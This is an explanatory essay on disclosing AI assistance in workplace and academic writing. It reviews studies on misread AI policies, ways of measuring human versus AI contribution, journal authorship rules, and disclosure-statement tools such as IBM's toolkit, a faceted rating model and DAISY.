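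Freelancers therefore misread the policies. When a client allowed AI only for minor tasks, freelancers thought they could use it considerably more than the client meant (*d* = 0.74). When a policy allowed AI as much as possible or for full automation, they thought they could use it less than the client meant. For "major tasks", their average judgment of the overall scope was close to the client's, but individual judgments varied widely. When asked whether particular uses were allowed, freelancers were wrong most often under the "minor" and "major" policies.

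Freelancers also misjudged when to disclose. When the policy allowed AI for minor or major tasks, most clients thought disclosure unnecessary, presumably because they had already given permission, but about half of the freelancers thought they had to volunteer it. When AI was banned, clients wanted to know if someone broke the rule, but freelancers often thought it safer to stay silent, because admitting to AI use would prove their misconduct. A ban may therefore discourage workers from disclosing the AI use their employer most wants to know about.

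Many of the policies were unclear. Some that supposedly banned AI allowed it for drafting. Others told workers to use "common sense", to avoid AI on "sensitive topics" without naming any, or to keep it out of "final decisions" without addressing how earlier steps shape them. Freelancers who had seen explicit AI policies from other clients interpreted new ones more accurately, so experience with explicit policies seems to help.

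### A disclosure ladder and a usable clause

Hwang and colleagues propose replacing the single threshold with a "disclosure ladder", in which the duty to disclose increases with the importance of AI's part in the work. The examples in the last column apply the ladder to Dana's company.

| AI's part | Duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | None | Correcting spelling in a report |
| Supportive | A brief note | Suggesting a structure for the report |
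| Substantive | A summary of the process | Drafting the report from the manager's notes |
| Fully automated | Approval beforehand, or an audit | Producing and sending reports with no one reading them |

The ladder spares people from reporting trivial uses and gives readers more information when they have more reason to want it. Nobody has yet tested whether it works better than a yes-or-no rule, and Hwang and colleagues call for such experiments. Its weakness is that someone still has to decide what is "minor" and what is "substantive", a judgment the freelancers got wrong.

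An employer can reduce that problem by defining each step with examples and questions the writer can answer. The experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests asking whether much of the AI's output went in nearly unchanged and whether the AI took the lead. A yes to either should move the work up a step, and the hours spent on it should not move it back down. The stakes should count too, and Oregon's policy requires disclosure to increase in proportion to risk. A chatbot's suggestions for the title of a staff newsletter and for Dana's rating are each a single sentence, but only the rating can lead to someone losing a job.

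Suppose the company's current policy reads: "Staff may use AI for minor tasks. Use common sense and disclose significant use." Every important word in it is open to argument. For managers' reports on staff, the company could replace it with this:

- **You may do this without saying so:** correct spelling and grammar, or shorten text you wrote, provided you reread the result.
- **You may do this if you say so:** draft the report from your own notes, or summarize case records and customer feedback.
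- **You may not do this:** ask AI to rate, rank or recommend a candidate, or put staff records into a tool the company has not approved.
- **What to state, at the top of the report:** which sections AI drafted or summarized, what you compared with the original records, and what nobody has checked.
- **If you have already broken a rule:** tell HR before the committee meets. We will not discipline you for a first breach that you report yourself.

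The clause follows a pattern that Hwang and colleagues recommend, listing permitted uses, prohibited uses and the content of the disclosure together. The last item is a version of their "safe harbor" for honest disclosure, included because the freelancers kept quiet about breaking bans. People may also find it easier to make a specific statement than to accept a bare label. Several people whom Wei and colleagues surveyed were willing to disclose if they could explain how limited the AI's part had been, but worried that a simple label would suggest they had done nothing.

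Under this clause, Dana's manager could have used the chatbot to draft his report if he disclosed it, but he could not have asked it for a recommendation. He would have known both rules before he started. The drawback is that the company needs a different clause for each important kind of document, and someone has to keep the examples up to date.

### If nearly all work involves AI

Some people think that disclosure loses its meaning once everyone uses AI. One participant in Fang and colleagues' experiment called disclosure unnecessary because AI use "is a common practice". A freelancer compared using AI to using Microsoft Office, which would surprise no client. One Microsoft worker surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues thought it irresponsible *not* to use AI.

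The objection holds for yes-or-no labels. If a committee reads 100 reports and 95 have the line "Written with AI assistance", it learns almost nothing from the line about any of them. For routine emails and memos, an employer could reasonably drop the label and tell everyone that staff use AI.

But the reports would still differ in ways that matter to the committee. One manager might have checked every figure while another checked none, and some might have let the chatbot decide what to write. Readers in the experiment cared about such differences, which are harder to guess when AI use is common because a polished report no longer shows that someone took trouble over it. One of the Microsoft workers complained of drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". In an office where AI use is common, it is therefore useful for people to disclose what they checked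 and which judgments they made themselves, and they can leave out the mere fact that they used AI.

"Everyone does it" is also a poor guide to what a particular reader assumes. The freelancers thought AI use was obvious, but their clients were much less sure. As expectations settle, Oregon's test should adjust by itself, because a reader who takes AI drafting for granted will not feel misled by it. Lists and ladders have to be revised, so Hwang and colleagues advise treating policies as numbered versions with a record of changes.

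The duty to disclose may also come to apply to people who assign work. One worker whom Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed wanted those assigning a task to say how much thought they expected from a person, for instance that AI may supply the outline but the task should still take six to eight hours. Similarly, a committee chair could tell managers before they write their reports that they may use AI for the prose but the assessment must be their own.

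## Recording who did what when human and AI work is mixed

The clause for Dana's company requires her manager to state which sections AI drafted and what he checked. He can do that only if he still knows when he signs. By then, he may have sent the chatbot a dozen messages, rewritten its second draft, pasted in a paragraph from last year's report and asked a colleague in HR, who may also have used a chatbot, to shorten the result.

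### Why the finished text doesn't show who did what

People and AI tools may overwrite one another several times before a text is finished, but the finished text contains only the last wording of each sentence. As with the report on Dana, it may look much the same whether AI supplied the judgments or only the wording.

Ideas taken from an AI leave no trace in the wording when a person writes them up alone. In *NIRVANA*, Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026) recorded every keystroke and every ChatGPT exchange while 77 US college students wrote an essay. One student pasted the assignment into ChatGPT, took ideas from the answer and then wrote the essay alone, so nobody could have found ChatGPT's part by reading it.

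Copying text between programs removes more of its history. When someone pastes 400 words into a document, its version history may show that they were added all at once, but not whether they came from a chatbot, a colleague's email or the writer's own notes. AI can also obscure who contributed what within a team. Imteyaz and colleagues give the example of someone who asks an AI agent to "clean up" the team's notes before sharing them. The agent may rearrange the argument so that one person's idea looks like another's.

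Asking people afterwards who did what is a poor substitute for a record. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each one, but copied half of the ideas and half of the sentences from a chatbot. About a week later, they tried to recall where each idea and sentence had come from. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

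| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Idea's source recalled correctly | Sentence's source recalled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People who had put an AI idea into their own words did worse than chance at identifying its source, usually taking the idea for their own. On average, they rated their certainty at 80 out of 100.

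The participants had no stake in these 40 quick ideas, so a manager may remember better who first suggested closing a warehouse. But people commonly take an idea from a chatbot and write it up themselves, and a client or journal may ask about it months later.

### One memo, several answers

In an invented example, an operations manager wants to close a warehouse and gives a chatbot three reasons: the rent is high, the roof leaks and few orders ship from there. The chatbot drafts a 1,000-word memo and adds a fourth reason, that the company's other warehouse could still reach every customer by the next day. The manager replaces 300 words with 300 of her own and keeps all four reasons.

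The chatbot wrote 700 of the final memo's 1,000 words, so AI's word share is 70%. The edit distance is the smallest number of words someone would have to insert, delete or swap to turn the chatbot's draft into the final memo. Here it is 300, or 0.30 when divided by the memo's length. AI's share of the reasons is one in four, or 25%.

The manager then asks the chatbot to reword the whole memo in a warmer tone and pastes in the result. AI's share of the words is now 100%, but its share of the reasons is still 25%.

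| Measure | What it compares | AI's part after her edits | After the rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word share | AI's words with all words in the final text | 70% | 100% |
| Edit distance | The AI's draft with the final text | 0.30 | 0 from the chatbot's last version |
| Information-based | How predictable the text is with and without the person's input | Depends on the text and the model | Depends on the text and the model |
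| Goal-level | Who introduced the reasons and requirements | 25% | 25% |

Edit distance also depends on which draft the final memo is compared with. The memo may be very different from the chatbot's first draft, which would look like heavy editing by a person even if the chatbot made most of the changes.

### Counting words and edits

The share of a text's words that came from AI is easy to compute when a program tracks pasted text. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a paper on AI writing tools, uses one version of this measure, the fraction of the final draft that comes from AI suggestions the writer accepted. It describes this as a measure of "surface-level" provenance, meaning where the words came from.

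The wording of a final text can misrepresent who did the work. Jelson and colleagues divided their students into four groups, and the 11 students in one group mostly wrote their own drafts, asked ChatGPT to rewrite them and pasted in the results. On average, only 9% of the words in these students' final essays were their own. A student could do all the thinking and drafting and still have none of their own words in the final essay.

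To give credit for such work, the researchers added a second formula, the human edit ratio. It divides the words the person typed plus all the words they deleted by the total words anyone added or deleted. The 11 students scored 0.64, compared with 0.06 for the 14 who had mostly pasted in a complete ChatGPT essay.

The warehouse memo shows how this repair can fail. Before the rewording, the manager has typed 300 words and deleted 300 of the chatbot's 1,000, so her ratio is 600/1,600, or 0.38. When she pastes the reworded memo over the old one, she deletes another 1,000 words, including her own 300, and the chatbot's total rises to 2,000. Discarding her own wording has helped raise her measured contribution to 1,600/3,600, or 0.44.

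Jelson and colleagues present the ratio only as an approximation of visible editing effort. They replayed some of the sessions and found that one student, whose text appeared to be a balanced mix of human and AI writing, had let ChatGPT choose the position and write the draft, then made small style changes. The students used GPT-3.5, which is now outdated, but the counting problems would be the same with a newer model.

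Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, tested a broader measure on people writing narration that describes videos to blind and low-vision viewers. Thirty beginners edited AI drafts, some generated from a bare instruction to describe the scene and others by a system that also used professional guidelines and the video's context. An editor can improve a description without changing its wording, by changing when viewers hear it. The researchers therefore combined changes in text, timing, playback and voice into one index, giving text and timing 45% each.

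By this index, AI's share averaged 67% for the basic drafts and 93% for the better ones. The same people edited both kinds, so the difference probably reflects the quality of the drafts more than the editors' diligence. A reader told only that a description was "93% AI" could not tell whether the editor had been careless or the draft had been good.

The index's correlation with the time people spent was 0.71, only slightly better than the 0.68 for plain edit distance. Time is also only a rough guide to judgment. Editors deleted 664 descriptions from the basic drafts, 549 of them because they repeated something nearby, which takes little thought to notice. In an origami video, a draft gave a turn of the paper as 45 degrees when the video showed 90, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. The correction changed a single number, which hardly affects any count of edits, but viewers who followed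 the uncorrected instruction would have folded the paper wrongly.

These counts also leave out the order of the work. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI help for people writing in online mental health support groups, several users who edited the AI's text described themselves as proofreaders. One said it would have worked better for the AI to refine what the user had written. *PeerPen* concludes that the order of the contributions may matter more than their proportions.

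### One report with several percentages

A real document can produce even more conflicting figures than the memo. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists used an assistant based on Google's Gemini to write a report of about 8,000 words on Atlantic Ocean currents, which went through 104 versions. The researchers then matched the sentences in the AI's draft with sentences on the same theme in the final report.

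Of the draft's 131 sentences, 123 had a match in the final report, so the scientists kept 93.9% of the AI's content. Of the final report's 288 sentences, 168 had no match in the draft, so 58.3% was new, which the researchers credit to the scientists. The two percentages are compatible because the first is a share of the draft and the second is a share of the report. AI also produced about 80% of the revisions. Gemini itself estimated that AI deserved credit for 25% of the content of the revisions, a figure the researchers say is hard to validate.

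The figure of 58.3% probably overstates the scientists' part in the wording. A sentence counted as theirs if it was absent from the AI's draft, but AI made most of the revisions and must have worded some of the new sentences at their request. The figure of 93.9% understates the scientists' part. The AI wrote its draft from an outline that they had already expanded from 798 words to 2,107, so some of the "AI content" they kept was originally theirs.

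Matching by theme can also hide important corrections. The scientists changed "medium" confidence to "low" in the report's claim that humans had caused the currents to weaken, but a sentence with that change could still count as kept.

### How much information the person supplied

Information-based measures avoid counting words one by one. A language model can calculate how probable a text is, and information theory treats an improbable text as containing more information. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, compare how surprising the output is to a model with and without the person's input:

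human contribution = [I(output) − I(output given input)] / I(output)

Here *I* is the negative logarithm of the text's probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the warehouse memo contains 2,000 bits of information for a model without the manager's prompt and 1,300 bits for a model with it. The prompt accounts for 700 of the 2,000 bits, so her contribution is 35%.

To test the measure, the researchers gave AI models different amounts of human material, ranging from a complete text for polishing to only a title or subject. The scores fell as the material decreased. Human judges compared 1,500 pairs of examples and agreed with the measure's ranking 95.93% of the time. This was a fairly easy test because the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most disagreements came from pairs that differed by less than 0.2. In real chats, one request to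 edit a text scored 92.86% human and one request for creative writing scored 16.14%.

This measure is fairer to the students who wrote their own drafts, because a rewritten essay is highly predictable from the original. But it credits the person with everything in the input, so applying it only to the last step of the memo would credit the manager with the 700 chatbot words she pasted in for rewording.

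The measure also gives short decisions very little weight. A yes-or-no answer contains one bit if both answers are equally likely, so the verdict Dana's manager reached on his own would count for almost nothing next to two pages of prose. Xie and colleagues warn against equating their measure with creativity or originality.

### Who shaped the goals

Goal-level measures ask who decided what the work should be. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, treat a goal as an outcome plus a set of requirements that someone could check, such as a day's travel plan that must include a rest after lunch. Their system, CoTrace, uses a language model to analyze a conversation in four steps:

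1. It finds the intended outcomes and labels each small action in the conversation as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither.
2. It lists the requirements and traces when someone created, revised or deleted each one.
3. It judges which earlier actions influenced each requirement, directly or indirectly. A chatbot's question can lead a person to add a requirement, for example.
4. It adds up the influence of the person and the AI, separately for shaping the goal and carrying it out.

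The researchers ran CoTrace on 638 publicly shared conversations about writing, planning, programming and data analysis. AI did 11–26% of the goal-shaping and 96–99% of the execution. Its share of the goal-shaping grew as the goals became more specific, and in data analysis it eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

How a person phrases a request also affects how much the AI decides. In simulations with AI models playing both user and assistant, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user could leave requests vague. A manager who asks for "a memo about closing the warehouse" leaves far more decisions to the chatbot than one who lists her reasons.

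People often don't notice these decisions. Ten participants planned trips with an AI, then rated their own and its contributions before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Afterward, they rated their own part in carrying out the work 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale, and nine said they had become aware of something they had missed. The study was small, and the numbers on the screen may have swayed the participants.

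CoTrace requires the conversation, so nobody can run it on a finished memo alone. It may also miss decisions that an AI agent makes without announcing them. In academic writing tasks, chat assistants introduced 33% of the requirements, while more autonomous agents introduced 5%. The researchers conclude that the agents took less initiative in shaping goals, but the agents may instead have put some of their choices straight into the work without stating them.

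Another problem with counting requirements or reasons is that they are not equally important. The chatbot supplied 25% of the reasons for closing the warehouse, but that figure is far too low as a measure of its influence if its reason, next-day delivery, is the one that persuades the director, and too high if the director ignores it.

### Keeping a record while the work happens

All of these measures depend on somebody having kept a record. There are four common kinds, each with gaps that another can partly fill.

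| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Keystroke log | Each addition, deletion and paste, with the time | Ideas taken from AI without copying any text |
| Version history | Earlier drafts and who saved them | Whether the person who saved a passage also wrote it |
| Authorship-tracking tool | Which passages came from AI and which from each person | Work in other programs, and who had the ideas |
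| Prompt archive | What the person asked and the AI answered | What the person did with the answers |

Jelson and colleagues combined keystrokes and chats in a tool that replays the writing of an essay. Pasted text appears as a sudden jump in the word count. They had to build their own ChatGPT window because an instructor normally cannot see what a student does in ChatGPT. An employer also cannot see what someone does with a chatbot on a personal phone.

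Authorship is harder to track when several people edit the same work. The editing tool that Do and colleagues built gives each new editor a share based on how much they changed and reduces everyone else's share in proportion. If the AI has 67% and the first editor 33%, and a second editor changes a fifth of the work, the AI's share falls to 53.6%, the first editor's falls to 26.4%, and the second editor gets 20%. The first editor loses credit even if the second changed only the AI's passages.

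A complete log doesn't settle how to treat the person it describes. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students acting as teaching assistants to review the chat logs of two students. The assistants found the raw logs slow to read, or read mainly the beginning. After using CoTrace, they changed three of their four estimates of how much the students had relied on AI. They still disagreed about what to do. For one student's work, one assistant gave a 0 and the other kept the original 100.

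### What a record can cost the worker

A record of AI's contribution also records the worker's activity. The editor the climate scientists used logged how long they worked as well as what they changed. The total was 46 hours and 33 minutes, or about three and a half hours per scientist. Buck and colleagues note that the log may have included some idle time and left out work done elsewhere, such as proofreading offline. That is harmless in a research project, but a manager at a company could use the same log as a timesheet and conclude that someone who reads drafts on paper is slow.

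Prompt archives may be even more revealing, because people ask chatbots about gaps in their knowledge that they don't want to admit to colleagues. The archive can also expose other people. If Dana's manager pasted in notes about her performance, the record of his work also contains information about her.

Kim and colleagues consider their method most appropriate when users consent to sharing their logs, for example to reflect on their own work. Consent is less meaningful at a job, where refusing may look like hiding something. Ye points out that workers who expect a log to count against them have reason to use private tools or avoid the systems that keep logs. The company then collects detailed records of its most open employees and learns little about the others.

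Records can benefit writers by helping them with their own work. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a paper on creative writing with AI, cites an earlier system that tracked where text came from. The system led writers to consider what the AI had contributed, which increased their sense of agency and ownership. This is a reason to let workers keep their own logs, and for the company to ask for them only if somebody challenges the work. A dispute about Dana's promotion could justify a request, but a manager's curiosity about who relies on AI most could not.

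### When contributions can't be separated

Some researchers doubt that better logs would solve the problem. Imteyaz and colleagues use the term "contribution dissolution" for the blurring of who contributed what, whose ideas were original and who is accountable. They argue that many people now develop ideas in conversation with AI instead of bringing finished ideas to it. If a person's thinking was never separate from the AI's suggestions, a log cannot separate them afterward. Colleagues who receive the work then cannot tell whether it reflects what the sender thinks, and the sender may not know either.

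They contrast a log of prompts with "witnessed contribution". When someone argues for an idea in a meeting, others can recognize it as that person's judgment, question it and hold the person to it, which they can't do with a log.

Ye's proposal that a person should own each important judgment fits this view, because it doesn't require a record of every prompt or revision. In peer review, these judgments might be how novel a paper is, what its weaknesses are and what to recommend. In journalism, they might include how to frame the facts and interpret sources. Dana's manager would have to answer the committee's questions about his ratings, however much of the wording he wrote himself.

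The studies of measurement support much of this, since percentages for the same document differ widely and even people with the same log reached opposite conclusions about it. Questioning the manager also tests whether they understand a rating, which a word count or an AI-text detector cannot do.

The blurring is often only partial, though. In the chats that Kim and colleagues analyzed, people still did most of the goal-setting. Imteyaz and colleagues state that they planned their workshop proposal without AI and used Claude and Grammarly to refine its language and structure. They could evidently tell their own contributions from the AI's in that case, and they accept that documentation works when contributions remain separable.

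### Why origin still matters

Whether AI had an idea first can matter even when a named person understands and defends the judgment. Suppose, as another invented case, that researchers write a 20-page proof with one gap that they cannot close, and an AI model closes it with a half-page lemma (a smaller result proved on the way to a larger one). AI wrote only about 2% of the text, but the proof would be incomplete without the lemma.

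Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, argue that a short lemma from an AI may deserve prominent disclosure, because its length does not measure its importance. They reject stating the AI's share of the work as a percentage, since time, text, proof steps, originality and importance would each produce a different number. Human and AI contributions also depend on one another. A person may simplify a problem in a way that makes the AI's lemma possible, and the lemma may then make the rest of the person's proof possible.

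They keep the origin of an argument separate from its verification. If the researchers check the lemma thoroughly, they can vouch for the proof, but the lemma still came from AI. A proof that people wrote almost entirely themselves is not fully verified if nobody has checked the AI's half page.

Checking is enough to establish who is accountable, as Ye could reply, but origin also affects who deserves credit, and other researchers can learn from it which method got past the obstacle. In an office, knowing the origin also helps people trace mistakes. If the chatbot misread the delivery data when it claimed that the other warehouse could reach every customer by the next day, the company needs to find other memos that relied on the same claim, and knowing that the operations manager takes responsibility for her own memo won't help with that.

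A company can also know where a piece of work came from even when nobody can vouch for it. Tian and Narayanan describe a 2026 result on the capacity of a communication channel that loses bits. AI agents developed the arguments, reviewed the proofs and drafted the paper. The researcher who directed them disclosed this and wrote that he did not fully understand the proof. Computer certificates support the numerical parts, but Tian and Narayanan infer that nobody had fully checked the reasoning connecting them to the claim.

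Tian and Narayanan suggest describing the main components that AI helped to develop, where people can distinguish them, and otherwise giving a general account of how the work proceeded. They do not ask for the origin of every step, which would be impractical to record. Public accounts often lack even this much detail. Tian and Narayanan examined 24 AI-assisted results in information theory, and for 11 of them the public accounts were too thin to classify how the researchers and the AI had worked together.

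The operations manager could follow the same approach and record the pieces of the memo that matter, with a person's name against each one.

| Part of the memo | Where it came from | Who checked it, and how | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to close the warehouse | Operations manager | Discussed with the finance director | Operations manager |
| Rent, roof and order numbers | Operations manager | She compared them with the lease, the survey and the order system | Operations manager |
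| Next-day delivery from the other site | Chatbot | A transport planner tested it on last month's orders | Operations manager |
| Final wording | Chatbot, from her edited draft | She reread it against that draft | Operations manager |

This record contains no percentages, keystrokes or prompts, and the statement the director sees could be even shorter. The manager should fill in the second column as she works, because a week later she may well remember the chatbot's reason as her own.

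## Writing the disclosure statement and assigning authorship

The operations manager's record of her warehouse memo lists where each part came from, who checked it and who answers for it. She still has to turn the record into a statement the director can read and decide whose names go on the memo. If a colleague had drafted the text and thought of the fourth reason, the manager would probably have named them as an author. Academic publishers have already had to decide whether to treat a chatbot the same way.

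### Why AI is not an author

Journals expect authors to take responsibility for a work as well as contribute to it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the four conditions for authorship set by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many medical journals follow. An author must have contributed significantly to the conception of the work or the analysis of its data, drafted or critically revised it, approved the version for publication, and taken responsibility for all of it.

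A chatbot can draft text and contribute ideas, but it cannot approve a version of a paper or take responsibility for it. Taking responsibility means answering readers' questions, correcting mistakes and facing the consequences of misconduct. If a chatbot's analysis turns out to be wrong, the journal can't ask the chatbot for a retraction or bar it from submitting again.

Keeping AI off the author list can give people credit for things they did not do. If a chatbot supplied a paper's key idea, readers who see only human names will assume that a person came up with it. Journals handle this by using the author list to show who is responsible for the work and a separate statement to show who or what contributed to it. Many already describe people's contributions using CRediT, a standard list of roles such as conceptualization and writing the original draft.

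The separation works only if a person can answer for the whole paper. Tian and Narayanan describe a researcher who disclosed that he did not fully understand a proof by AI agents. He was honest about the proof's origin, but it is hard to see how he or anyone else could have taken responsibility for the whole paper, as the ICMJE requires.

### What journals ask authors to state

*AI Disclosure with DAISY* reviewed the policies of 11 major publishers. All prohibit listing AI as an author. They typically exempt help with grammar, style and basic editing, but require disclosure when AI generates text, code, tables, images or ideas. They commonly ask for the tool's name and version, the parts of the work it affected, and what it did there. The table gives the ICMJE's rules and those of four publishers.

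| Body | What authors state | Where |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | How they used AI | The cover letter, and the acknowledgments for writing help or the methods section for data work and figures |
| Elsevier | The tool, its purpose and the authors' oversight | A separate declaration at the end of the paper |
| Springer Nature | Use of a language model beyond copy editing | The methods section |
| ACM, the main computing society | Any use of generative AI to create content | Usually the acknowledgments |
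| IEEE, the engineering society | The system, the sections it affected and the level of use | The acknowledgments |

Funders may ask for more. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* describes a policy that Brazil's research council, CNPq, issued in March 2026. The policy requires researchers to declare every use of generative AI at any phase of their work, naming the tool and the purpose, and bars them from submitting AI-produced content as their own writing.

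Of these rules, IEEE's is the most helpful to readers because it identifies the sections that need care. A version number helps someone repeat an analysis but is little help in judging whether a paragraph is right. Readers also can't learn what the authors checked from the usual promise to take full responsibility.

Workplace advice puts more emphasis on human review. Anthropic's *Writing an AI diligence statement* recommends naming the tool and the specific tasks it was used for, describing the human review, and stating who is accountable. The NIH Library's *Generative AI Usage Toolkit* (2025) includes a form for documenting AI use, a checklist for deciding whether attribution is required, and a guide to drafting the statement.

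### How much credit people think AI deserves

Publishers refuse to call AI an author, but workers are more open to it. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine producing a piece of writing with a partner, which was an AI system for 77 of them and a human colleague for 78. The employees rated how much authorship the partner deserved for each of 18 kinds of contribution, on a scale from none to sole authorship. The table gives the average rating for six of these.

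| What the partner did | Credit for an AI partner | Credit for a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | None | Acknowledgment |
| Revised tone and style | Acknowledgment | Secondary author |
| Added new ideas | Secondary author | Secondary author |
| Wrote about half the text | Secondary author | Equal author |
| Turned the person's notes into cohesive writing | Equal author | Equal author |
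| Wrote the full text on request | Primary author | Sole author |

The type of contribution mattered most to participants. Changes to content, such as new ideas, earned clearly more credit than changes to form, such as better structure. The amount of writing also mattered, but more to participants who imagined a human partner than to those who imagined an AI, perhaps because a person might need an afternoon to write 700 words.

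For an AI partner, initiative also mattered. An AI that produced a complete text unasked received more credit than one that did so on request (2.48 against 1.85, on a scale where 3 is sole authorship). When the AI only made recommendations, the researchers found no significant difference between asked and unasked. By these judgments, it makes little difference to the chatbot's credit whether the operations manager asked for another reason or the chatbot offered one unprompted.

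People gave AI less credit than they gave a colleague for most of the same contributions. Some said that a person had to start the work and decide whether to publish it, and others saw AI as a tool, like a spelling checker. One participant wanted to be able to write to an author with questions, which is similar to the reason journals give.

Dana's manager had a chatbot turn his notes into a report. Oddly, the average survey participant would have made the chatbot an equal author for that, though opinions on this item varied widely. The survey is also limited because everyone worked for one company, the situations were imaginary, and nearly a third of the participants developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their jobs.

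The chatbot would qualify for several levels of credit on the warehouse memo: an acknowledgment for the warmer tone, secondary authorship for the fourth reason and primary authorship for writing most of the text. No single level describes the memo well, so the manager would do better to list what each contributor did than to rank them.

### Signing text that doesn't feel like one's own

People who think AI deserves credit may still leave it out. Draxler and colleagues had 30 people produce postcards in four ways: writing the text alone, editing an AI's text, choosing between AI texts, and being given an AI text. The AI was GPT-3, an early language model. Participants then posted each card to a blog using a form with an empty author field.

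Participants tended to say that the text of the AI-written cards belonged more to the AI than to them. Yet in each of the three AI conditions, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author, and most entered their own names. The researchers call this the "AI ghostwriter effect".

In a second study, 96 people received two finished postcards, one supposedly written by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though AI had written both. This time the form offered a list of possible authors, and 71 people named the AI while 79 named the human ghostwriter. So people sometimes leave out a human helper too, but less often than an AI.

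Among people who had simply received an AI text, the share who named the AI rose strikingly, from 7 of 30 in one study to 71 of 96 in the other. Draxler and colleagues point out that the list let participants see at once that they could name the AI. The studies had different participants, so the list may not explain the whole difference. But an employer can easily replace an empty "Author" field with separate fields for the responsible person and for AI's part.

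Both studies took place before publishers had settled their rules, and a postcard matters less than a report on a colleague. Draxler and colleagues' participants also knew which texts came from AI, whereas in a later memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, many people mistook an AI's idea for their own after a week. A list of possible authors can't help someone who has forgotten where an idea came from, but specific questions about the work might.

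### Three tools for writing a statement

IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit grew out of the credit survey. According to IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, users report how much of the work they did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The toolkit then produces a statement in a short or long form, modeled on Creative Commons licenses. The researchers attached the short form "AIA No AI 1.0" to their own paper. The toolkit accepts whatever answers users give, so it relies on their honesty.

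The faceted model, by Geraldo Xexéo, splits AI's part into separate scales called facets. Its core has three:

- **Form** runs from F0 (no changes to existing text) through spelling, grammar and local style to F4 (restructuring the whole argument).
- **Generation** runs from G0 (a person wrote it) through autocomplete, a simple prompt and a detailed prompt to G4 (a long conversation) and G5 (a designed process with several steps).
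- **Evaluation** runs from E0 (nobody reviewed it) through automated checks, partial review and full human review to E4 (several reviewers or independent checks).

A writer can add three more facets: intent (why the writer used AI, which can extend to help with the argument itself), control (who directed the work) and traceability (whether records would let others reconstruct it). The ratings can cover a whole document or a single paragraph. Separate scales prevent the common mistake of assuming that a polished text has been checked.

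Xexéo rates his own article F4, G4, E3 for the core facets and I4, C2, T2 for the others. He acknowledges that more facets mean more work and can create false precision if authors cannot reliably tell neighboring levels apart. The article contains one worked example and no test with readers, so it is unclear whether two people would rate the same text alike.

DAISY, short for "Disclosure of AI-uSe in Your Research", is the only one of the three with a published test of the statements it helps people write. Its designers combined the publishers' policies with ideas from 11 academics, who sketched their own disclosure tools in four online sessions. Eight of them had never written an AI disclosure. One said she would never think to declare AI help with language, then remembered that she had used AI to think of paper titles.

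Most of the academics outside human-computer interaction wanted something quick and easy, and several asked what counts as AI use. DAISY is therefore a form that lists six activities: brainstorming, coding, analysis, writing, figures and tables, and language editing. The author chooses a level of AI use for each, from none to high, and can add a short note on what the AI did and where. Other parts of the form cover the tools, the data the author gave them, safeguards, human review and a statement that people remain responsible. DAISY turns the answers into a paragraph that the author can edit.

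The designers then asked 31 academic authors to pick a paper they had worked on. Each wrote a disclosure unaided, used DAISY to generate one, and edited the result. The researchers scored every statement on six items publishers ask for: the tool, its version, where in the paper the author used it, why, how much, and who is responsible.

| Average for 31 authors | Unaided | DAISY's text | DAISY's text after editing |
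|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 260 | 388 | 388 |
| Items included, out of 6 | 1.90 | 4.42 | 4.19 |
| Comfort with using it, from 0 to 10 | 6.68 | 7.16 | 8.00 |
| Authors who preferred it | 9 | 7 | 15 |

The extra 127 characters, roughly 20 words, mostly covered details that authors had left out. Without help, 16% of authors stated where in the paper they had used AI, compared with 81% in DAISY's text, and 13% stated how much they had used it, compared with 74%. Most authors had already stated the purpose without help.

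Average comfort rose, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.137). The researchers had thought it might fall because a fixed format could leave authors less control. With 31 people, the study could easily have missed a modest change in either direction.

Statements written with DAISY were more complete partly because DAISY asks for the same items that the researchers counted. Everyone wrote the unaided statement first, so some of the improvement may come from a second attempt. The researchers could not check what the authors had really done, so even a complete statement could be wrong.

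One pair of statements nonetheless suggests that the questions led to a more accurate disclosure. Without DAISY, the author mentioned help with grammar and claimed that the authors had written all the content. With DAISY, the same author disclosed that AI had also drafted or rewritten some text and generated or revised several figures and tables. The author also corrected which version of ChatGPT was named. Another participant first thought that no disclosure was necessary, then realized that AI translation and advanced grammar tools might count.

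Several authors disliked the automatic wording, and one said it "sounds like a robot". Another pointed out that reviewers might read too much into a word like "few". These objections help explain why the editable version was the most popular.

### The warehouse memo in three formats

Applying each tool to the memo shows how much the format determines what a reader can learn. The manager supplied three reasons. The chatbot drafted the text, added the reason about next-day delivery and later reworded everything. The manager reread the result, and a transport planner tested the delivery claim.

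With IBM's toolkit, her answers would come out roughly like this:

> Primarily AI-generated. AI added new content and changed the style. A person prompted the AI, and reviewed and approved the result.

In the faceted model, the whole memo might be:

> F3, G4, E3, I4, C2, T2

These ratings mean local changes of style, text from a conversation with AI, full human review, AI help with the argument, a person guiding the work, and prompts available to anyone who needs them. Some are debatable, because two requests barely make a conversation, and the planner's test might justify E4 for the paragraph about delivery but not for the rest.

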